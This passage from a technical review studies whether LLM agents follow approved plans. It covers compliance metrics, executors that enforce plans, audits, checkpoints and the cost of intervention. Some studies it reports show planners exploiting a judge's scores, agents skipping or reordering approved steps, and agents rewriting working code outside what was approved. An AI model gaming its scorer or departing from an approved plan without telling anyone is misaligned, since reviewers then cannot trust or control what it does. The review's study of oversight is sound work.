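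The inequality applies directly to text plans, such as when a model judge picks the best of 256, but the size of the effect may be very different. The robot planner chose again at each of 150 steps, so small errors could carry it into unfamiliar situations, while a text planner usually writes one plan. The scorers were small networks trained on at most 2,000 labels, and a large language model has far more information about plans than they had about drawers. The robot planner also exploited the scorer by searching as it acted, not through training.

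Evidence from text suggests the same. In Goel and colleagues' study, the training grader's scores kept rising after a stronger grader's had leveled off, and Qian and colleagues' model copied its plans. Neither result shows how much worse such plans would do if an agent carried them out.

A team that trains a planner on a judge's scores should test the judge on plans from the planner's current version, since a judge that was accurate on older plans may not be accurate on new ones. The team should execute some of the highest-scoring plans and a few that the judge scored almost equally. Training on the results of executed plans avoids the judge's mistakes, but if the reward is for passing tests, the planner isn't rewarded for handling cases the tests leave out, such as a time zone missing from a calendar program's tests.

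## Measuring whether the agent carries out the approved plan

A reviewer who approves plan A for the calendar bug expects the agent to reproduce the wrong date with a test before changing any code. If the agent skips the test and edits the first suspicious line, the approval doesn't apply to what it did. A score based on executed runs already reflects such departures, as long as the executor stays the same.

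In most agents, nothing forces the actions to match the plan. The model reads the plan alongside error messages, file contents and its own earlier reasoning. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "advisory" and expect its influence to fade as the run gets longer and more text follows it.

The alternative is to build the plan into the control flow, the part of a program that determines what runs next. For plan A, a program could give the model the steps one at a time and block edits to the calendar code until a new test fails. The model then can't skip or reorder the steps, although it still chooses the actions within each step and can do them badly.

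A program that strictly follows the plan also carries out the plan's mistakes. In He and colleagues' currency task, for example, the strict executor never made the second transaction.

### Scoring a run against the plan

Liu and colleagues developed a way to measure plan adherence and applied it to SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model fix reported bugs. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases:

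- Navigation (N): find and read the relevant files.
- Reproduction (R): write a test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): edit the application's code.
- Validation (V): test the patch, using new tests.

A program labels each action with its phase. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction if it happens before the first edit to the application, and as validation if it happens afterwards. Running the project's existing tests counts as outside the plan. To check the program, two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand, and the agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

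The labels produce three scores. Let $m$ be the number of phases in the plan and $u$ the number of other kinds of activity in the run:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{planned phases that occur}}{m} \qquad \text{order} = \frac{L}{m} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{m}{m+u}$$

To find $L$, write down the step at which each phase first occurs, in the order of the plan. $L$ is the length of the longest increasing sequence that remains after crossing out any numbers that are out of place. Liu and colleagues call the three scores plan phase compliance (PPC), plan order compliance (POC) and plan phase fidelity (PPF). Overall plan compliance (PC) is their geometric mean:

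$$\text{PC} = (\text{PPC} \times \text{POC} \times \text{PPF})^{1/3}$$

In one of their examples, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 on a test before it had looked at the code. It read files in steps 5 to 7, made its first edit in step 8 and began validation in step 10. In the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Crossing out the 5 leaves 1, 8, 10, so $L$ is 3. All four phases occur, and if no activity falls outside the plan,

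$$\text{PC} = \left(1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$$

In another example, the agent read files in steps 1 to 3, edited the code in step 4 and submitted the result. Only two of the four phases occur, so coverage is 1/2. They occur in the right order, but $L$ can be no more than 2, so the order score is also 1/2:

$$\text{PC} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

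Neither run fixed its bug, so a score of 0.91 does not guarantee success. The formula also has some odd effects. A skipped phase lowers two of the three scores. Running a project's existing tests is usually sensible, but an agent that does so after completing all four phases in order gets 0.93, hardly better than the agent that wrote a test before reading the code.

A bigger limitation is that the scores ignore what the agent does within a phase. An agent could read the calendar's display code, write a test, edit the wrong function, run the test again and still score a perfect 1. The study also used a general plan that SWE-agent gives to every model for every bug, and nobody had approved it.

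### How four models treated the same plan

Liu and colleagues analyzed 21,120 trajectories from four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The models worked on real bugs from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, under eight plan settings. One setting was the standard plan. The table shows how the other seven affected the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified.

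| Change to the standard plan | Effect on bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Plan removed | Fewer for all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Fewer for all four |
| Validation left out | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
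| Patch moved before reproduction | Almost no change for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral |
| Plan repeated every five steps | More for all four |

Devstral went through the phases of the standard plan in order but added activities of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but often left phases out or did them in the wrong order.

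For Devstral and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs had significantly higher compliance than failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs complied slightly more, though this too could be chance. Liu and colleagues explain that GPT-5 mini skips reproduction on easy bugs, where the report often contains enough information to find the fault, and follows the plan more closely on hard ones. Difficulty therefore affects both compliance and success, so a simple comparison of the two can mislead even when following the plan helps.

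The experiments that changed the plan are better evidence, because they kept the bugs the same. They show that a plan can help even a model that follows it poorly. The two DeepSeek models followed the plan less than Devstral did, but their performance fell more without one.

#### Incomplete plans

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral used workflows learned in training, which often included reproducing the bug. When the plan skipped from navigation to patching, they reproduced the bug less often and fixed fewer bugs, even though they followed the remaining phases almost perfectly. A reviewer who shortens a plan by deleting a step may therefore keep the agent from doing something it would have done without a plan.

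The results for DeepSeek-R1 are weaker evidence for this. When the plan left out reproduction, the model kept writing its tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended in 349 cases. But the same thing happened in 413 cases when the plan was complete and the only change was a summary added at the end. Altering the instructions seems to have caused the errors, regardless of what the change was.

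#### Reminders

Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success of all four models but raised measured compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the benefit must have come from something the phase labels don't capture. Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from drifting into side issues such as exploring unrelated folders, which an agent can do without leaving the navigation phase.

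The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* uses shorter reminders, because repeating all the instructions every few steps uses tokens, mostly on instructions that aren't relevant at that moment. Its program sends a reminder when the model is likely to go wrong. For example, if the model reports that the job is complete with an item left on its to-do list, the program sends a message naming that item. The message is still only advice, but the program keeps track of the list so the model doesn't have to.

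### When departing from the plan is better

Each of the four models also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues counted 31 such cases across the models, excluding bugs whose results varied between repeated runs. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect test to reproduce the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although Liu and colleagues suspect that it may sometimes have remembered the solution from its training data.

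Written instructions can also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on 40 projects in which AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, conflicted with the existing code. The agents' choices matched the code only about 4% of the time. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. In one project, it replaced a set of named values with plain text to follow AGENTS.md, which broke the tests that relied on those names. Adding one sentence to make the agents follow the code raised the share of matching choices to 91%. With that sentence, both agents also reported the conflicts they found in every run. An approved plan can go out of date in the same way if someone else changes the code before the agent starts.

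An agent has good reason to depart from a plan when it finds evidence against something the plan assumes, such as the guess in plan B about the display code. But forgetting a step, or finding it difficult, is not evidence that the step was wrong.

Even a justified departure from the plan can go beyond what the reviewer approved. Suppose an agent fixing a calendar finds that the real fault is in a date library that other programs share. Reading and testing the library is harmless, but changing it could break those programs, which also matter to the reviewer, so the agent should ask first.

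Success alone is also poor evidence that departing from the plan helped. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, a system that watches for plan violations during a run, and assesses it with Liu and colleagues' measures. The paper infers that activity outside the plan appears productive because the runs succeeded. But an agent can also succeed despite wasted steps, and only a comparison with runs that lack those steps could show whether the steps helped.

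### Building the plan into the executor

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared plans used as advice with plans built into the control flow. The comparison used three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores), Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks), and SWE-bench Verified.

Each model worked in three ways. In the first, it acted one step at a time without a plan. In "Plan+ReAct", it chose a type of plan, wrote one and then acted one step at a time with the plan in its context. In "Planning-as-Routing", it chose a type of plan and a program passed the task to an executor built for that type. There were four of these matched executors:

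- Predefined: write the whole plan first and follow it without changes.
- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the remaining steps if necessary.
- Hierarchical: divide the task into subgoals and smaller subtasks, and give these to separate workers.
- Search: write up to four competing plans, carry out each from a fresh start, and have a model judge pick the best run.

#### How often plans survived as advice

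For Plan+ReAct, a rule-based program checked whether each trajectory contained every checkable step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the share of trajectories that passed, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
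| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but this leaves out Gemma on SWE-bench Verified, which preserved only 12.1% of its plans. Some of the longest plans were rare, so the figures for them are rough.

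Longer plans are preserved less often partly because one missing step is enough to fail the check. On ALFWorld, the three models preserved an average of 41% of plans with four or five steps, as they would if they carried out each step independently with a probability of about 82%. At the same rate, they would preserve about 28% of plans with six or seven steps, but the actual average was 12%. On Mind2Web, the same calculation predicts 19%, and the actual average was 21%. Longer plans therefore seem to make agents less likely to carry out each step on ALFWorld, but not on Mind2Web.

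All these rates depend on a program's check, which people often disagree with. Two annotators independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on 71, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 (Cohen's kappa 0.35). The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues reasonably note that the annotators disagreed with the program about as much as with each other. But with agreement this low, the program's result for any single run is weak evidence, and the true rates could be well above or below those in the table.

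By contrast, agreement on Liu and colleagues' labels was near-perfect because deciding whether an action edits code is much simpler than deciding whether a whole run carried out a particular plan. For example, one ALFWorld plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then find a second one. The agent went to the sofa first, then found both pillows on an armchair and carried them to the sofa. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it followed the plan.

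#### Success with matched executors

Oota and colleagues report that matched executors raised DeepSeek's success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures compare Plan+ReAct with whichever executor did best on each benchmark, which was search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench Verified. The full results for DeepSeek are more mixed:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan+ReAct | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
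| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |

The predefined executor comes closest to holding an agent to an approved plan, because it can't change the steps. Compared with Plan+ReAct, it raised DeepSeek's score by eight percentage points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench Verified, but lowered it by ten on WebArena. Most of DeepSeek's large gains must therefore come from other things its best executors do, such as dividing up the work or trying several plans, rather than from strict adherence to a fixed plan. Gemma, which did very badly with Plan+ReAct, gained much more from the predefined executor, rising from 15% to 52% on ALFWorld and from 13%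 to 25% on SWE-bench Verified.

Someone would also have to know in advance which executor to use. When DeepSeek chose the executor itself, it succeeded in 72% of ALFWorld tasks and 42% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models' choices did no better than randomly assigning the same mix of choices to tasks.

Search gets extra attempts, an average of 3.35 per task. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same judge pick the best run. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success from 44% to 53%, far below the 92% for search. Success was still only 60% when a task counted as solved if any of the three runs succeeded, so extra attempts don't explain most of search's advantage on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search, 41% against 40%.

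Search is harder to use outside a benchmark because each attempt needs a fresh start, which is possible with a copy of some code but not with a payment or an email. Also, a person's approval of one plan doesn't cover the other candidates.

Building a plan into the control flow doesn't ensure that the agent finishes it. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical executor planned 13.7 units of work per task and completed 2.0, yet it had the highest success rate. The sequential executor completed every step, but it could rewrite the remaining steps as it went, so a reviewer would not have seen the final version of the plan it completed.

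### Execution errors under a correct plan

An agent can also fail while trying to follow the plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) separates mistakes in dividing up a task from "action-level" errors, in which the agent has a suitable plan but takes the wrong action, such as running a command with the wrong option.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) measured such errors by giving web agents correct plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had marked the essential intermediate goals for each task. A model turned these goals into short plans, and the researchers corrected the wording and added missing requirements. One task was to find the GameStop nearest to a certain zip code, look up its opening hours, and set it as the home store.

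With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. The plans had only about three subgoals each, so if the chance of completing each one were the same, GPT-5 nano's 38.5% would correspond to about 73% per subgoal.

The agents had trouble both reading the pages and learning from what happened. With GPT-5 nano, about a third of all actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of its attempts to go straight to a URL led to pages that didn't exist. One action in six took the agent off the website it was supposed to use. Agents also repeated actions that had already failed.

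When GPT-5 nano had to write out each action and its target in full, 34% of its actions were invalid. This fell to 2% when it picked from a numbered list of possible actions, although it then tended to choose arbitrarily when unsure.

These were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones should do better. GPT-5 nano also judged whether each subgoal and task was complete, including in its own runs, so the figures are approximate. Still, approving only correct plans would not have made these agents reliable.

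*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that didn't even require reading a web page. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the plan named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

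If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. This falls to one half at

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement per step therefore allows much longer plans. In the experiment, however, accuracy also fell as the run went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Simple steps are thus no longer much of an obstacle for strong models, but a real plan also includes steps that are hard in themselves.

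### A procedure for auditing adherence

An audit needs the record of what the agent did, because the finished work often doesn't contain enough evidence. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the written instructions in software projects with the changes that agents later made. They had to leave out instructions like "run the linter" (a tool that checks code for common mistakes), since nothing in the files shows whether the agent ran it, and plans contain many such steps.

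Adherence was mostly all or nothing. Agents followed 54% of the 2,053 checkable instructions in every relevant change and 37% in none, so the average of 60% describes very few instructions. The median instruction had only three relevant changes, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely, but the pattern remained among instructions with at least five. The measurement was rough, because 29% of the automated checks in a sample did not correctly test the instruction.

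The following procedure combines these lessons. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Save the approved version of the plan and the complete log of actions and results. The agent's closing summary is not a substitute for the log.
2. Before reading the log, turn each step into a check that names an action, what it applies to and the evidence it should leave. For "trace where the date changes" in plan A, the log should show the date's value at several points in the program. Mark the steps whose order matters, and list what the agent was supposed to leave alone.
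3. Look first for actions that nobody can undo and for changes outside the approved scope. One of these can matter more than a high score on everything else.
4. Match the log to the checks. A program can find edits and commands, but a person should judge the rest. Have two people judge a sample separately. If they often disagree, the steps are too vague to audit, and the planner should write more specific ones.
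5. Record coverage, order and outside activity separately. Suppose an agent carrying out plan A traces the date, corrects the code, writes the test and then runs all the tests. Its overall compliance is 0.91, but nobody has seen the new test fail, so it may not reproduce the bug at all. Running it on the old code would settle this.
6. For each departure, note what the agent had just learned, whether it reported the change, and whether the reviewer should have had a say.
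7. Over many runs, calculate how often the agent carries out each step. If it regularly skips one, find out whether the step is useful. If it is, have the program enforce it, for example by refusing to submit the work until the tests have run.
8. To find out whether stricter adherence would improve results, run the same plans from the same starting points with and without enforcement. Comparing faithful and unfaithful runs from everyday work can give the wrong answer, because an agent may follow its plan most closely on the hardest tasks, as GPT-5 mini did.

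## Correcting the plan at checkpoints during execution

At a checkpoint, a person or a model can inspect the remaining plan and change it before the agent carries it out. An audit can explain a failure, but only after the agent has done the work.

A reviewer at a checkpoint also knows more than a reviewer at the start. For example, once the agent carrying out plan B has printed the date at a few points in the program, the reviewer can see whether the display code is really at fault. The reviewer can also tell from the log if the agent has drifted, for instance by rewriting three screens without ever reproducing the bug. By then, less of the plan still needs a decision.

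How often to recheck a plan probably depends on how often something unexpected happens during execution. *PilotRL* (2025) varied how often a small trained agent updated its own plan in BabyAI, a simulation in which agents follow instructions in a grid of rooms. Updating every five steps instead of every step cut the success rate by about 15% and made the runs longer. However, the agent had trained with updates at every step, which favors that setting. On well-defined data tasks, *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that agents that wrote a full plan and replanned only when necessary could be as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, while using fewer tokens.

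### Choosing when to stop

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After each step or phase | A false assumption that the finished step exposes | Mistakes in the middle of a long step, and whatever a tired reviewer overlooks |
| Before an irreversible action | A wrong payment, deletion or message | Hours of harmless work toward the wrong goal |
| When the agent seems stuck | Repeated actions that have no effect | Steady progress on the wrong thing, as in plan B |
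| At the user's request | Anything the user recognizes as wrong | Whatever happens while the user isn't watching |

Frequent stops wear reviewers out. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 13 people who corrected and ran faulty plans in sessions of one to three hours. Participants carefully checked intermediate results at first but later accepted plausible outputs without checking, even as their trust in the system's editing features grew.

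Stopping before irreversible actions requires knowing which actions are irreversible. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, divide actions into reversible ones, irreversible ones, and ones that a further action can compensate for. They also point out that editing a plan changes what the agent will attempt next without specifying what it must leave alone. In their example, an agent that postpones a briefing by a day must change the calendar entry and the team announcement but not the flight booking. A reviewer at a checkpoint should therefore look at the state of the calendar and the booking as well as the list of steps.

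Detecting a lack of progress is hard because an agent that repeats an action may just be waiting for a page to load. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Plover, that operates desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Plover counts as stuck only if it repeats a sequence of actions and its recent screenshots look alike. It reduces each screenshot to a short digital fingerprint and treats the screen as unchanged unless two consecutive fingerprints differ by more than 40 bits. If these are the 64-bit fingerprints that the researchers use in their evaluation, this test would rarely register a change, because even unrelated images would typically differ by only about 32 bits.

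A more selective approach is to replan only when evidence contradicts the plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replans when its partner's behavior contradicts its beliefs. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode, compared with 43 times when replanning every ten steps and 119 times when a language model decided, for about the same reward. A planner could similarly write down what it expects to find, such as "the date is correct when it reaches the display code", and replan if that proves false. This would catch only the false assumptions that it had written down.

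The monitor in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) can withhold a coding agent's next action and send advice so that the agent revises its own plan. It pauses for a human only when the agent needs information, authorization or a preference. The monitor's training labels also take into account whether the agent could already recover without help, which is sensible because some mistakes can be left alone.

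### Repairing the rest of the plan

Suppose the agent carrying out plan B has added its new formatting function and edited three of the eleven files. A test then shows that the date is wrong before it reaches any of them. A local repair would go like this:

1. **Freeze the completed work.** Pause the agent and save the current files and the record of what it has done.
2. **Locate the faulty assumption.** Find the earliest claim in the plan that the new evidence contradicts. Here it is the claim about the display code, which comes before any of the edits.
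3. **Revise only the pending steps.** Replace the edits to the other eight files with a step that traces the date back to where it first goes wrong. Freezing the record doesn't undo the edits to the first three files, so add a step to remove them if they are no longer useful.
4. **Show the change.** Put the old and new pending steps side by side, with the reason for the revision, and get approval.
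5. **Resume from the current state.** Check the result of the first new step before letting the agent continue.

Plover enforces the freeze in the format of its plans. If $C_t$ is the list of completed steps at time $t$ and $U_t$ the list of pending ones, an update can replace $U_t$ but must leave the completed steps as they were:

$$(C_t, U_t) \rightarrow (C_t, U_{t+1})$$

The planner can edit one pending step, rewrite a short sequence, or replace all the remaining steps. When a user asks for a correction, the program shows the proposed plan next to the current one and waits for approval.

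Models have the most trouble with the second and third steps of the repair. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) tested models on mathematical tasks and found that even commercial ones were right less than 65% of the time when judging whether a run was correct. They had more trouble finding the cause of a mistake, and still more turning an explanation into a useful next step.

The wording of the correction matters too. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), two small models played 50 text-based games in which a program rejected invalid moves. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised success by 42 to 44 percentage points over ordinary error messages. Without the alternatives, the feedback barely helped. So for the calendar bug, "check the server's time conversion or the stored dates" is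 probably a better correction than "the display code is fine", if the reviewer knows enough to give it.

#### Local repair or a new plan

The user can instead type a new prompt and let the planner start over. This is quick for the user, but the new plan may repeat finished work or drop a test the reviewer had asked for, and someone has to read the whole new plan.

Restricting the planner too tightly can also make its repairs less accurate. He, Kim and colleagues took correct plans, broke them in known ways, and gave a model instructions for fixing them. When the model saw and rewrote only the selected steps, the other steps stayed unchanged, but only 54.5% of the repaired plans for math problems led to the right answer. Showing the model the whole plan while still limiting its edits raised this to 65.7%. Having it regenerate the whole plan raised it to 84.0%, and at least 97% of the other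 steps still stayed unchanged across the different kinds of repair.

Local repair did slightly better than regeneration when a step needed rewording (90% against 86%), but much worse when a step had to be added (13% against 86%). A new step often matters only if later steps use its result, and local repair kept those steps fixed. The experiment suggests letting the planner read the whole plan and change any pending step. It doesn't support starting over in the middle of a run, because these plans had no completed work to lose.

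Some tasks suit local repair better. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to fix travel itineraries after a canceled flight, a full hotel or a closed attraction. A program that repaired the affected parts succeeded nearly as often as a competing method on single disruptions, and its successful repairs kept much more of the itinerary the traveler had accepted.

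### Plover's repair test

Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of work in browsers and office programs. In earlier results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Plover uses, had failed all 38. Without help, Plover completed 12, partly completed 10 and failed 16. The first author then intervened during a second run of the 26 tasks it had not completed, by typing instructions, marking the screenshot or editing the plan.

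| First run, without help | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success | Failure | Interventions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2.31 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 2.04 |

Twenty-three of the 26 improved, with about two interventions each. But the paper doesn't report a second run of the same tasks without help, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the interventions.

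The first run gives a reason to worry about this, because nearly a third of the tasks on the list of failures succeeded without any help. If the remaining 26 had succeeded at the same rate on another attempt, about eight of the 17 full successes would have happened anyway. That estimate is probably too high, because the 26 tasks had now failed twice and some of the first 12 successes may have been due to Plover's planner. Still, retries can matter a lot. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached their best score on a set of puzzles, 18%, when they just got another prompt with their progress saved. More informative feedback didn't raise either model's score above that, although GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% with feedback that included suggestions.

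The reviewer was also unusually well qualified, because they were an author of the system and probably knew how the first runs had failed. Venkatesan and colleagues call the result an upper bound rather than a measure of typical users. Each correction took less than 30 seconds, but this doesn't seem to include the time spent watching the agent and noticing the mistake.

In four tasks, a planning error caused the run to drift without making progress. One of these runs succeeded fully, one succeeded partially, and two failed despite three or four interventions each. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that some planning errors need to be corrected before execution starts, because their effects spread through the steps that depend on them.

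### Alternating planning and execution in Cocoa

Plover's users step in when something goes wrong, whereas *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes stopping and replanning part of normal work. Cocoa is a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes a plan for a question, such as how to find and summarize papers on a topic. The user can edit each step and assign it to the agent or to themselves.

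In Cocoa, the user can run one step at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to the user, and can switch between these modes during the run. After each step, the user can correct the output, for example by removing irrelevant papers and adding ones the agent missed, and later steps then use the corrected list. If an edit to one step makes the following steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them with new suggestions.

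Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chat window with the same underlying agent for another. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly. Participants spent about a third of each Cocoa session just reading outputs, compared with over half of each chat session.

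Some participants ran one step at a time to avoid wasting later steps on bad results. Others let the agent run ahead because they could still go back and change something. These reasons help explain why people might want checkpoints, but the study didn't measure whether the research came out better. The chat used for comparison also had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the benefit of replanning during the run from the benefit of having a plan at all. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a system with an editable plan before execution would have been another strong comparison.

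Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, especially strategic decisions and close reading. Some held a good intermediate result fixed and tried different ways of continuing from it. Participants also wanted Cocoa to keep the steps it replaced during replanning, because the old outputs could still be useful.

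### Early and late corrections

A correction can be right and still come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a piece of information from a task and supplying it at a chosen point in the run. The table shows the share of cases in which an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which data to use. Each row covers 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

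| Tasks and missing information | 10% of the way | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use, goal | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Programming, goal | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Programming, input | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, knowing the goal early helped a lot, but most of the benefit was gone if the agent learned it 30% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues explain that these tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and usually have one correct approach, so a few wrong actions use up much of the run. In the programming tasks, even very late information helped, perhaps because an agent can rewrite its code. The programming results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than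 none.

Agents are also poor at pausing for a checkpoint on their own. In 300 separate sessions on office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively.

No experiment seems to have compared correcting the strategy with correcting single actions, at the same moments and with equally good advice. The closest is the study of everyday tasks by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, in which only editing the plan could fix the missing currency sale and only checking actions could fix the wrong itinerary.

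### When a checkpoint pays

The value of a checkpoint depends on how often the plan is wrong, whether the reviewer can tell, and how much work is left to save. Measured in minutes, the average gain is

$$\text{gain} = w\,n\,G - (1-w)\,h\,D - c$$

where

- $w$ is the chance that the plan is wrong
- $n$ is the chance that the reviewer notices and fixes a wrong plan
- $G$ is the work this saves
- $h$ is the chance that the reviewer damages a good plan
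- $D$ is the work this costs
- $c$ is the cost of the review.

These numbers for the calendar bug are invented. The job takes an hour, 40% of plans are wrong, and damaging a good plan wastes 40 minutes. The table's figures for each checkpoint apply when it is the only one.

| Checkpoint | $n$ | $G$ | $h$ | $c$ | Average gain | Pays if $w$ is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the run | 25% | 60 min | 10% | 4 min | −0.4 min | 42% |
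| After 10 minutes, when a test shows where the date goes wrong | 80% | 50 min | 5% | 2 min | 12.8 min | 10% |
| After 50 minutes | 90% | 10 min | 5% | 2 min | 0.4 min | 36% |

For the middle row, the calculation is 0.4 × 0.8 × 50 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 40 − 2 = 12.8. The last column comes from setting the gain to zero:

$$w^* = \frac{c + hD}{nG + hD}$$

The checkpoint after 10 minutes works best because the reviewer has real evidence and most of the work is still ahead. Adding the 50-minute checkpoint to it would lose about three minutes, because only about 8% of plans would still be wrong by then.

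The answer also depends on how much the reviewer's time is worth compared with the agent's. If a minute of the reviewer's time is worth ten of the agent's, $c$ rises to 20 and even the middle checkpoint loses about five minutes. But if the next action could delete data that would take ten hours to restore, a checkpoint with the original $c$ and the middle checkpoint's other numbers would save time even if only 2% of plans were wrong.

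The damage term can be large in practice. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, had a small model monitor agents and intervene when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Their formula leaves out the cost of review and counts successes instead of minutes:

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, $r$ is the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of successes that intervention turns into failures. In a pilot on ALFWorld with the model Qwen-3-8B, $p$ was about 89%, $r$ 12% and $d$ 56%, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the best method raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On a set of questions that need several searches, however, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to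 below 40%.

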